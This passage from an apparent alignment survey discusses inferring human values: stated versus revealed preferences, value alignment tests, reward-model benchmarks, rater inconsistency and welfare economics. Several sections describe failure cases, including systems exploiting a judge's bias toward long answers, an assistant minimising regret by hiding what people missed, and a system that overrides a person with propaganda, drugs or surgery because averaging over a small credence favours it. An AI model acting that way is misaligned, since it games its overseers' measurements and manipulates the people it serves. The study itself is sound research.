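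The disagreement between engagement and stated preference is strong evidence that they don't both measure what users value. But it doesn't show that the stated preferences are correct. The possible echo chambers are a reason to doubt them, because people may mark down a post for coming from the other side even if they would be glad to have read it.

A small calculation shows what the two measurements can establish together. Suppose a user's clicks imply that an angry post is worth 1.0 more to her than a calm one, while her survey answers imply that the calm one is worth 0.5 more. Let $v$ be the true advantage of the angry post, $a$ the extra pull of outrage on her clicks, and $b$ the amount by which she marks the angry post down to look respectable. Then

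$$v+a=1.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v-b=-0.5$$

Subtracting gives $a+b=1.5$, so the analyst learns the total size of the two biases but not the size of each. If the whole 1.5 comes from outrage, $v$ is −0.5 and the calm post is better for her. If it all comes from respectability, $v$ is 1.0 and the angry post is better.

He does learn something if he is confident about the *direction* of each bias. If outrage can only inflate clicks and respectability can only lower ratings of angry posts, then $v$ lies between −0.5 and 1.0. That range includes zero, so he still can't rank these two posts. If clicks and ratings both favoured the calm post in another pair, he could rank that pair without knowing the size of either bias.

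He can also try to reduce one of the biases. Suppose he collects the ratings anonymously and her preference for the calm post shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. If anonymity only relieved her of the need to impress anybody, $v$ can't be below −0.1. But anonymity may also have had other effects, such as making her careless, so this assumption needs its own evidence, just as the one about swapping the default did.

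### Inferring values from other values

Some of a person's values can also be inferred from others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) says he can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never seen how this person behaves around scorpions. He infers this from other things that almost everyone values, such as health. He argues that AI systems could use the same kind of inference to work out what people want in situations where nobody has yet had to choose.

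His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An ordinary IRL program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. She actually wants it because she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. De Font-Reaulx represents the value of an outcome $o$ as its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$ that she cares about:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

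If avoiding the flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 8%, its impact is 12% of 100, or 12. If the injection itself is worth −5 to her, being vaccinated has a total value of 7.

De Font-Reaulx offers this as a way to extend a value model to new outcomes, but an analyst could also use it as a check. The analyst could ask Miriam how bad the flu is and how well she thinks the vaccine works, calculate the 7, and compare it with a value inferred from her behaviour at the clinic. Suppose she keeps putting off the appointment, and the behavioural model gives vaccination a value of −3. The difference between the two figures suggests that something other than her opinion of vaccination is keeping her away.

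Whether the calculated value is independent depends on which error the analyst is worried about. Procrastination, habit and defaults make what a person does differ from what she wants. The calculation doesn't use her behaviour at the clinic, so these influences can't distort it there, though they may have distorted whatever evidence he used for her dislike of the flu. It is therefore a useful second measurement if he is worried about how these influences affected her behaviour at the clinic.

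It doesn't protect against errors in how Miriam connects means to ends. De Font-Reaulx says he is extending the assumption of instrumental rationality from actions to values. If Miriam has never connected the vaccine with her own chance of catching the flu, the formula will assign her a desire for the vaccine that she doesn't have. False beliefs cause a similar problem. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they think it is harmless, and he leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. The formula can represent both what the smoker wants now and what they would want with accurate beliefs, but choosing between the two requires a normative assumption.

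The formula also can't rule out a model that reverses all of a person's values. Impact is a difference between average values, so reversing the sign of every value reverses both sides of the equation. If Miriam's values were reversed to 100 for the flu, 5 for the injection and −7 for vaccination, they would be exactly as coherent as her real ones. Checking for coherence can show that a set of values contains a mistake somewhere, but it can miss a set that is wrong throughout.

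### How much agreement is worth

When two methods disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one of them is wrong about the person's values, provided that they really measured the same thing at a time when she wanted the same thing. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two methods can agree by sharing an error. Suppose each method typically misses the true value by 1 unit:

| Correlation between the two methods' errors | Typical gap between the methods | Typical error of their average |
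|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The more errors two methods share, the more closely they agree and the less the second one adds. An analyst who chooses two methods because they usually agree may therefore choose the least informative pair. He should first list what could distort each method, then look for a second method that avoids the distortion that worries him most. For example, if he worries that someone answering a questionnaire about gambles doesn't understand them, another such questionnaire is a poor check, but her reaction to living with an outcome might be a good one.

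For example, all five methods used to value ill health asked the students to imagine years of pain and limited movement from a short written description. If the students imagined those years as worse than they would be, all five utilities would be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error. People who already live with the condition could supply a measurement without that error. But they may also have lowered their expectations or come to enjoy new things, so a higher figure from them would still need interpretation.

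## Asking people to judge the learned values

If two methods disagree about what a person wants, an analyst can show that person both results and ask which is right. People can judge the results without knowing how they were obtained, so a mistake in the psychology used to learn a value model need not affect their judgment. But a reward function may assign numbers to millions of situations, too many for anyone to check, so the analyst needs a few questions whose answers show whether the remaining numbers are right.

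### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this task to designing a driving test. They call an agent exactly aligned with a person if its policy is optimal under her reward function $R$. It is aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, from every starting state $s$,

$$V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi'}_R(s)\le\epsilon$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward she could expect from $s$ onwards, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is the reward she could expect if the agent followed its policy $\pi'$ from $s$. The aim is to find the shortest test that aligned agents pass and misaligned agents fail.

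Brown and colleagues assume that her reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the agent maximises a sum of the same features with its own weights $w'$. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ list how much of each feature follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as she would want. The agent is aligned if, for every best action $a$ and every inferior action $b$,

$$w'\cdot\bigl(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\bigr)>0$$

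Each inequality is a possible test question, but many are redundant. Suppose an assistant chooses roads for a driver who minds paying £1 as much as losing 2 minutes. Her journey has four junctions, each with a toll road that is faster than the free one:

| Toll | Minutes saved | Her choice | The assistant agrees if it minds £1 as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 5 | Pay | Less than 5 minutes |
| £1 | 4 | Pay | Less than 4 minutes |
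| £2 | 3 | Don't pay | More than 1.5 minutes |
| £4 | 3 | Don't pay | More than 0.75 minutes |

The two middle rows are enough, because an assistant that gets both right must mind £1 as much as losing somewhere between 1.5 and 4 minutes, and so also gets the other two right. An assistant with exactly reversed values, which likes delays and tolls, fails both questions. An assistant that wants nothing also fails both, because it is equally willing to take either road and a right answer requires preferring one. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a robot crossing an island gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two comparisons between routes are enough to verify any rational robot there.

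Exact verification is provably possible if the tester can read the agent's weights, ask what reward or value it gives to particular states, or ask which of two routes it prefers. A value model is easy to test in these ways because the tester can calculate its answers. If the tester can only watch an agent act, no finite test is exact. For example, an agent that picks at random between a right and a wrong action on each question has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a ten-question test.

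The guarantee for the driver covers only those four junctions. At a fifth, where £1 saves 3 minutes, she would pay, but an assistant that treats £1 as equal to 3.5 minutes would not. Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards, but each question is a specially built environment in which the tester sees the agent's entire policy.

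All this requires the tester to know her own reward function, which few people could write down. For a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues therefore collected preferences between pairs of manoeuvres, inferred a range of plausible weights from them, and used those weights to generate the test. With a simulated tester whose weights they knew, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these needed only six of the 100 comparisons collected. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

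When the tester doesn't know her reward function, the analyst has to infer her weights from her answers, so the answer key again depends on a psychological model. Suppose the person who usually keeps the default supplies the answers, and every question describes A as her current plan. If the default misleads her, the key will wrongly rank A above B, and a value model with the same mistake will pass the test while a correct one fails.

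### How developers test reward models

Developers test the reward models used to train language models in a similar way. They give the reward model a prompt with several answers and count how often it scores the answer labelled as right highest. The meaning of a good result depends on where the labels came from.

Some benchmarks test reward models against the choices of people much like the raters who supplied the training data. *JudgeProfile* (2026) separates such datasets, including votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, from datasets whose labels the benchmark's makers supplied. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time on general prompts and 88% on mathematics. A public one did so 60% and 71% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Because these benchmarks test prediction, a reward model that has learned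 to overrate confident answers will score well if the visitors and the original raters overrate them too.

Other benchmarks use answers that someone can check. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers labelled by objective correctness, and one half of PPE, which has 2,555 prompts from tests of subjects such as mathematics and programming. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also chose correctness for *RewardBench 2*, because they considered people's preferences too subjective a target. Most of their 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the best reward model they listed averaged 84%. It scored 98% at recognising answers that stay on topic, but 66% at recognising answers that follow a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

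A program can check whether an answer contains a "u", whatever the raters thought of it. The check is therefore independent of their biases, but it reveals little about values, since no program can check whether a user would prefer a blunt answer or a gentle one. Some labels in such benchmarks are less independent. For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues accepted a label when two language models agreed on it, and then spot-checked the results.

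Labels from language models can make a test circular. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) takes its labels from AI judges' scores for research reports, and guards against circularity by having people verify the labels and by leaving the two main judges out of the models it tests. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates how much a shared bias can distort an audit. If a system improves by raising its scores from one judge, and a later audit shares some of that judge's bias, the audit overstates the improvement by the shared fraction times the growth in the bias. For example, if a system gains 10 points by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, an auditor that shares 60% of that bias will overstate the improvement by 6 points. Using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee a low fraction, because judges from different model families can share a bias.

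A third group of tests examines whose values a reward model has. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, object that most benchmarks are built as if everybody wanted the same thing. They tested 24 reward models on prompts that express differing preferences, and the best chose the right response 49% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also labels answers by whether they follow one user's specific criteria. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used evidence from outside the training data, comparing seven reward models with American opinion surveys covering 60 demographic groups. The models agreed most with people from the South and those with less formal education. Elle stresses that the survey questions have no correct answers, so the comparison can show whose opinions a reward model favours but not whose it should favour.

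Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a source of error that none of the checks on psychology would reveal. They asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every word in the vocabulary. One reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained their own pairs on identical data. Some of what looks like the raters' values therefore came from the underlying language model. Anyone can see this by comparing the models' highest-scoring words.

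Even a reward model that passes all these tests may fail once a language model trains against it. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1 bad answer in 100. A system that tries 100 bad answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the judge approves, and training will favour that one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that training can improve the true reward in some cases and lower it in others, even when every score for ranking accuracy is the same and so is every distance between reward functions measured on the test set, including distances like STARC. The cases it constructs differ only in the policy from which training starts. Testers therefore also need to judge what a system produces after training.

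### Judging again after the consequences

People may judge better once they know how things turned out. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks for a rating right after a conversation with a chatbot. It asks again when later browsing or email suggests that the user has acted on the advice, for instance when a booking confirmation arrives for a trip planned with the chatbot. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 recorded conversations and gave second ratings for 71. When their trust in an answer changed, it mostly fell, usually because they had checked the answer against other sources. Eight people are too few to estimate the general size of the effect, but the result shows that immediate and later ratings can measure different things.

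*RLHS* (2025) proposes that an AI system simulate the consequences of a chatbot's response, so that raters can see them before judging instead of waiting for the real ones. This stops the chatbot from earning a high rating by predicting a happy outcome that won't happen, provided that the simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's own account.

The analyst still has to decide which later judgement counts, and that choice is a normative assumption. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a person's reflective endorsement of a course of events by her preferences at the time of evaluation, so it can change over time. A hiker may hate a walk in the rain, be proud of it the next day, and forget it within a year.

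### Judges who contradict themselves

A judge also has biases, moods and false beliefs, so interpreting her verdict takes a psychological model, just as interpreting her choices did. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of inconsistent ratings from two datasets of human ratings. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and another wording 0. When prompts differed only in wording, about one in six pairs of ratings by the same person were more than 30 points apart.

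Such errors don't simply average out. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce better reward models.

They recommend repeating some questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options. This takes little effort and identifies people who have no settled view. It can't identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the intended meaning is "comforting". It would also miss a rater misled by a default if option A is pre-selected every time she answers.

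*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes designing the interface and instructions so that raters behave more as the assumed psychology predicts. This could make ratings easier to interpret, but raters have their own aims. The paper cites evidence that people who know their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it better norms. For example, a rater who enjoys gossip may mark it down because she thinks a machine shouldn't spread it.

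### Modelling what the judge believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) deals with one part of the judge's psychology, her false beliefs about what she is judging. In a well-known early experiment, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand praised it for grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. An analyst who knows what they believed can treat the praise as evidence that they value grasping, rather than that they value a hand in front of a ball.

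Lang and Forré suppose that people care about certain features of what an AI system does. Let $R(\omega)$ be how much the judge likes feature $\omega$, let $f_\omega(\xi)$ be how much of it the behaviour $\xi$ really contains, and let $e_\omega(o)$ be how much of it she believes is present when she observes $o$. The true value of the behaviour and her rating are then

$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega f_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_\omega e_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

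The analyst knows her ratings, what she believed when she gave each one, and which features each behaviour really has. He wants to find $R$, or at least enough of it to calculate $G$. Ambiguity remains if some change to $R$ would leave every rating the same but alter the true value of some behaviour.

In one of their examples, a reviewer rates pieces of code. Suppose that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her, a syntax error −2, simplicity 1 and validity 3. The table shows what she believes about each piece:

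| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Piece 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Piece 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Piece 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Piece 4 contains a vulnerability that she missed. An analyst who assumes that she sees everything will work out from the other rows that validity is worth 3 to her. Since she also gave piece 4 a 3, he will conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities. An analyst who knows that she missed it avoids this mistake, but he can't tell whether she dislikes vulnerabilities, doesn't mind them or even likes them, because she never believed that she was looking at one.

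One more example settles it. Suppose she notices the vulnerability in another valid piece of code and rates that piece −2. Validity is worth 3, so the vulnerability must be worth −5. She is still wrong about piece 4, but the analyst can now correct her rating of it from 3 to −2. Without a model of her beliefs, he would have two pieces of code with the same features and ratings of −2 and 3. Averaging the two ratings would make a vulnerability worth −2.5, half as bad as she thinks it is.

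In general, the ambiguity vanishes if the true feature list of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists of features she believed were present. Roughly, this means that she has at some point recognised each feature that matters, in combinations varied enough to separate their effects. If the analyst knows nothing in advance about her tastes, this condition is also necessary. Background knowledge can replace some of the examples. In another of Lang and Forré's cases, a child called Alice rates stories. The analyst knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons equally strongly, which makes up for a missing story.

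The result is useful because it holds even if the judge is sometimes wrong. But the analyst must know when the judge is wrong, which amounts to having a psychological model of the kind this check was supposed to avoid. Lang and Forré relax this requirement a little by letting the analyst use a broader model, provided that it can represent everything the true model can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

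The formula also assumes that a person's rating follows exactly from her beliefs and values. If she is lenient towards code with friendly comments, the analyst will conclude that she values friendliness, or will attribute the effect of her leniency to other features of the code. Modelling her beliefs accounts for what she thinks she is looking at, but doesn't correct biases like this leniency.

### Regret, answers and lies

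Armstrong accepts the return of psychology. He and Mindermann proved that some normative assumption is unavoidable, so he thinks the analyst should choose a good one and state it. In *normative assumptions regret*, he tries assuming that people's expressions of regret are accurate.

Suppose a man has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. If we treat his words only as behaviour, they could mean anything, since he might just enjoy saying them. If we assume that his regret is accurate, he prefers the sword. This still doesn't show that he is rational, because he may have tried to lie about his preference and done it so badly that he told the truth. But suppose he can also act to improve his chance of getting the sword, and does so in many variations of the experiment. The account in which he is rational is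 then simpler than one in which he bungles both his actions and his lies, always in matching ways. Preferring simpler accounts therefore starts to help once we assume that his regret is accurate, although it doesn't help without that assumption.

The assumption is only roughly right. The man may be speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given him the present. One reader imagined somebody who regrets every choice, so that we could learn nothing from their regret. Armstrong also warns that an assistant guided by regret alone might just minimise regret, for example by keeping people from learning what they missed. In the default example, the person may say after a year with A that she wishes she had switched to B. This supports the reading that the default misled her, unless B just happened to do well that year.

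A broader assumption would accept people's considered answers about their values. But people lie and deceive themselves. Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions* that trying to fix this by training a system on statements labelled true or false amounts to asking people again, because the labels are human answers too. He would rather start by choosing the emotions and the stories about ourselves that we consider important, train a system to recognise those, and then have it use them to interpret people's answers.

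Armstrong illustrates what these stories contribute with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more to a seller who has complimented them than to one who has insulted them. In the third, the seller again compliments or insults them, and the exchange is broadcast to the world. The behaviour has the same form each time, but Armstrong calls the first a bias, the second something in between, and the third perfectly rational. He thinks we judge this way because we consider our pride and reputation relevant to what we care about, but not random numbers. He concedes that other people and cultures would judge differently which behaviour is biased and which is rational.

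*Using lying to detect human values* suggests testing the answers with a lie detector. Engineers could train it on statements about facts, where they know the truth, and then apply it to statements about values. This assumes that people show the same signs when lying about values as when lying about facts. The main weakness, which a commenter pointed out, is that a lie detector would miss the many people who sincerely believe they hold values they don't live by.

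### Clickbait and the developers' own judgement

Armstrong also replies that developers can often rely on assumptions they share with everyone else, as long as they know they are doing so. His example is the clickbait detector mentioned earlier, which a social media company might build to clean up its feeds. Its programmers apply their own view of what users want when they choose the examples, label the posts it finds, and decide when to stop training and what counts as an error.

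The same procedure would produce a good dog detector, because whether a photograph shows a dog doesn't depend on what anyone wants, while whether a post is clickbait does. Armstrong still thinks relying on the programmers' view is usually acceptable and may be the only practical method for now.

He draws two warnings from it. First, people's shared sense of what others want follows no simple principle, so a detector that has learned it from one kind of post may fail on another and need new corrections. Second, developers' assumptions will sometimes differ from users'. For example, a programmer who finds celebrity gossip worthless may label it clickbait, though some readers look forward to it all day.

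The company can look for such differences by having users label a sample of posts without seeing the programmers' labels. It should compare the results for separate groups of users, because an average would hide a small group's objections. Elle's comparison of reward models with opinion surveys separates groups in this way. Having users label posts can't reveal an error that they share with the programmers, such as the belief that people ought to prefer serious news.

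### Whether judging needs weaker assumptions

Judging a finished value model requires less from a person than inferring it did. The driver's two answers are enough to approve any assistant that would choose correctly at her four junctions, even though they can't show that £1 is worth exactly 2 minutes to her. Her biases matter only if they change one of those answers. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage is general. In their idealised setting, two questions are enough to verify a reward function approximately, while the number needed to learn one grows with the number of states.

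The analyst can also choose the conditions under which people answer. Records of past behaviour reflect whatever defaults, deadlines and distractions were present at the time, but he can ask his questions without a default and give each person a week to answer. He then needs to assume only that answers to these questions, asked in this way, are more likely to be right than wrong. If five people share the values in question and each judges correctly 80% of the time, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If they all err on the same questions, for example because the wording misleads them, the majority will be right only 80% of the time.

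These assumptions are weaker but of the same kind. Giving a verdict is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it, and the verdict can always be modeled as a mistake by choosing a suitable planner. The advantage also shrinks as the matter becomes harder to judge. Lang and Forré's reviewer knows that vulnerabilities are bad but doesn't know that piece 4 contains one. Where possible, the analyst should ask her how much vulnerabilities matter and leave finding them to security experts and automated tests.

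He could tell the person with the default that she takes A 73% of the time when A is pre-selected and 12% of the time when B is, then ask which she would like to have. If she chooses B, and does so again a month later with the options in a different order, he has good evidence that the default was misleading her. If she replies that she likes to keep what she has, he has evidence that the default's pull is part of what she values. In both cases he assumes that her informed answer outweighs her habit. She can understand that assumption and object to it, which she could hardly do with a planner. If her answer changes from one month to the next, both readings remain possible.

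## Acting when several readings of a person remain

If the checks don't rule out either reading of the default, an assistant that finds the person with A must still choose whether to leave her with A or move her to B, and watching her for longer won't help it choose.

### Why the odds never move

Armstrong illustrates the problem in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a joke theory of physics, in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour either theory over the other, so their relative probability never changes. This doesn't matter to physicists, because both theories make the same predictions. Observation also can't favour either of two readings of a person that predict the same behaviour, but an assistant would treat her differently depending on which one it accepted.

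Let $M$ be the reading in which the default's pull is a mistake and $L$ the one in which she really likes keeping what she has. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing some data:

$$\frac{P(M\mid \text{data})}{P(L\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid M)}{P(\text{data}\mid L)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(L)}$$

Any record of her choices is equally probable under both readings, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and the analyst ends with the odds he started with.

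If the pull is a mistake, B is better for her by 0.5, so moving her gains 0.5. If the liking is real and worth 1.5, moving her loses 1.0. With a credence of $q$ in "mistake", moving her is right on average only if

$$0.5\,q-1.0\,(1-q)>0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad q>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

An analyst who puts the probability at 60% should leave her with A, and one who puts it at 70% should move her. Observing ten thousand more choices would not make them agree. Settling the question would be worth most to an analyst who puts the probability at exactly two-thirds, because he loses a third of a unit on average whether he leaves her with A or moves her.

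One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out an exception in the physics case. Someone who cares about angels would pay to stop others from changing his initial credence in them, even though his predictions would stay the same. An assistant is in a similar position because it cares about the hidden quantity, the person's values. Whoever sets the assistant's initial credence decides what happens to her, so that credence is a normative assumption. Her considered answers can shift it only if the analyst has already assumed that they are evidence about her values.

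*Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) describes several policies that depend on the same question. For example, many people stay in a health insurance plan when another offers the same coverage for less. A regulator might consider abolishing the more expensive plan. If switching is a real burden, abolition can only hurt these people, because they would already have switched if it were worth the trouble. If they never thought about switching, abolition gives them a better plan for almost no effort.

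Some Americans don't claim a tax credit for low earners, and their behaviour may have more than one explanation. If claiming is as burdensome as their behaviour suggests, making it slightly easier barely helps the people it persuades to claim, because they were already close to indifferent. If they forgot about the credit or overestimated the paperwork, they gain substantially. An economist who only wants to predict how many people will claim usually doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

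### Acting only where her choices agree

An analyst could refuse to pick a reading and act only where a person's own choices never conflict. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, built a theory of welfare on this principle. They describe a choice by the set of options $X$ and an *ancillary condition* $d$, a feature of the situation that may affect what she chooses but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to her welfare. The prominence of a default is one of their examples. If $C(X,d)$ contains the options she is willing to choose, then $x$ is better for her than $y$, written $xP^*y$, when

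$$y\notin C(X,d)\quad\text{for every } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available}$$

In other words, she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$.

This relation has no cycles. Suppose it ranked $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$, and $z$ above $x$. She must choose one of the three, and whichever she chooses, the option ranked above it was also available, which contradicts the ranking. Any relation that ranks more pairs conflicts with at least one of her choices. If it ranks $x$ above $y$ where $P^*$ doesn't, then she chose $y$ on some occasion when $x$ was available, and that choice was a mistake under the other relation.

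The drawback is that $P^*$ often ranks very few options. The person in the example picks A 73% of the time when A is the default and 12% of the time when B is, so $P^*$ ranks neither above the other. Any randomness in her choices has the same effect, because $P^*$ ranks one option above another only if she never chooses the lower-ranked one.

An analyst could loosen the relation by counting $x$ as better than $y$ if she picks it more often whichever is the default. With a pull of 1.5, this ranks two options only if their values, apart from the pull, differ by more than 1.5. A and B differ by 0.5, so they remain unranked. If B were better by 5, the looser relation would rank it first. The two readings would also agree, because even if the pull were a real liking worth 1.5, it couldn't make up for a loss of 5.

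Bernheim and Rangel similarly prove that their own relation approaches the standard economic criterion as a person's inconsistencies become small. They concede that the relation can be "extremely coarse" when the person's choices conflict severely.

An assistant that follows this rule leaves her with whichever option she has. She ends up 0.5 worse off if she has A and the pull is a mistake, but the assistant never goes against a choice she has made. A company that must pick a default for new customers can't use the rule.

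To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that a person made while misunderstanding what was available. For example, American visitors to Britain may look only left before stepping into the road, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, if the person with the default never opened the page describing B, the analyst might discard the choices she made when A or B was pre-selected and keep only those she made without a default. She picks B in 62% of the remaining choices, which ranks B first under the looser relation. But, as Goldin and Reck point out about insurance, people may ignore the alternatives because they sensibly expect that searching isn't worthwhile.

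A person could say which of her choices should count, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that this only adds another choice. Suppose she picks fruit when she orders lunch a day ahead and cake when she orders at the table. If she must decide in advance which order to honour, she is again choosing away from the food, as she was when she picked fruit. Her decision can't settle whether that distance makes her wiser or just less aware of what she will enjoy. A further choice about that decision would raise the same problem.

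This approach has no planner, but it still contains an assumption about what matters to her. An analyst who calls the default an ancillary condition has already decided that having A is no part of what she likes about A. If he instead treats "keeping A" and "switching to A" as different options, her choices no longer conflict, and the result favours the reading in which her liking is real. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line in different places, and argue that their framework at least reveals the source of the disagreement. That is an advantage over a planner hidden in a formula, but the analyst still has to decide what matters to her.

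### Whether there is a rational self beneath the errors

Both readings assume that she has a fixed ranking of A and B. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people generally have such rankings. They criticise methods that try to reconstruct what a person would have preferred without her errors, including the one Bleichrodt and colleagues use to correct patients' answers. In their view, these methods treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell distorts decisions, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would reach consistent preferences.

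In one experiment, for example, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who tends to take whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not determine which is better for him, and he feels Joe's inclination to take whichever is in front. They can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by following it. If they are right, removing every error from Joe's reasoning might not produce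 a stable preference.

This suggests a third reading of the person with the default, in which she has no ranking of A and B until circumstances give her one. If moving her does neither good nor harm in that case, the two-thirds rule changes slightly, and the assistant should move her only if "mistake" is more than twice as probable as "real liking", however probable the third reading is.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work they criticised, replied that we can identify other mistakes without imagining an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that her sugar binges damage it, and regrets each one, we can reasonably say that she would prefer to avoid them. His example is convincing because her concerns, beliefs and regrets all support that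 conclusion, but a person who keeps a default option without comment may provide no such evidence.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* instead defends the reconstruction of preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, whatever process produced them. Her corrected preferences are the ones she would have if all of these fit together. This doesn't require an inner agent, but a person can usually become consistent in more than one way. For example, a student could value the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 in both situations.

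According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, such approaches differ mainly in which of two axioms they use to infer welfare from behaviour. The first is that a person's welfare doesn't depend on the context of choice, and the second is consumer sovereignty. For the person with the default, the first implies that at least some of her choices are errors. The second, if it means that her choices determine what is good for her, suggests that A is better when she has A and B is better when she has B. These are roughly the two readings the analyst started with.

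### Averaging, or guarding against the worst

An assistant can instead keep every reading and weigh them against each other. The two-thirds rule does this by averaging, which requires a credence and also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both readings. But an assistant can infer only the product of value and the Boltzmann formula's $\beta$ from her choices, so it can't confirm that the two readings share a $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1 in the "real liking" reading but 0.5 in the "mistake" reading, the gain from moving her is 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half.

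The analyst must also decide which readings deserve any credence. Another reader of Armstrong's post described someone who drinks coffee every morning. In one reading, she would rather not drink it but can't wake up without it. In another, she is making a mistake by not taking heroin, because she would act as if she wanted it once she had tried it. Both readings can predict her present behaviour, and most people would dismiss the second only because they already have views about what is good for her.

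A more cautious assistant could minimise its greatest possible regret. Leaving her with A risks a loss of 0.5 and moving her risks a loss of 1.0, so it should leave her with A. This rule needs no credences, but its answer depends heavily on which readings are listed. If two of them are exact opposites, the half-maximal regret result limits how far any choice can reduce the greatest possible regret.

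Naik and Reck study compromises between averaging and extreme caution. In their framework, a planner who is averse to risk or ambiguity rates a policy lower when the person's choices imply more widely differing effects on her welfare. Suppose the credence in the "mistake" reading is 90%. Moving her gains 0.5 if that reading is right and loses 1.0 if it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.35. An improvement to A that is worth 0.2 under both readings has a lower average, but a cautious planner may prefer it.

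Averaging has a more serious danger, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe in an appendix. They imagine a system that can either leave a person alone or override her and make her pursue a goal it chooses, perhaps by propaganda, drugs or even brain surgery. The system assigns nearly all its probability to her original values still being what counts, but a little to the new goal having become what she really wants.

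With some illustrative numbers, suppose she would earn 100 by her original values if left alone. The system finds a goal so easy that she would score 400 on it, while still earning 98 by her original values. If it gives a 1% probability to the new goal being what counts, the average value of overriding her is

$$0.01\times 400+0.99\times 98=101.02$$

This is more than 100, so the system overrides her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a tiny probability.

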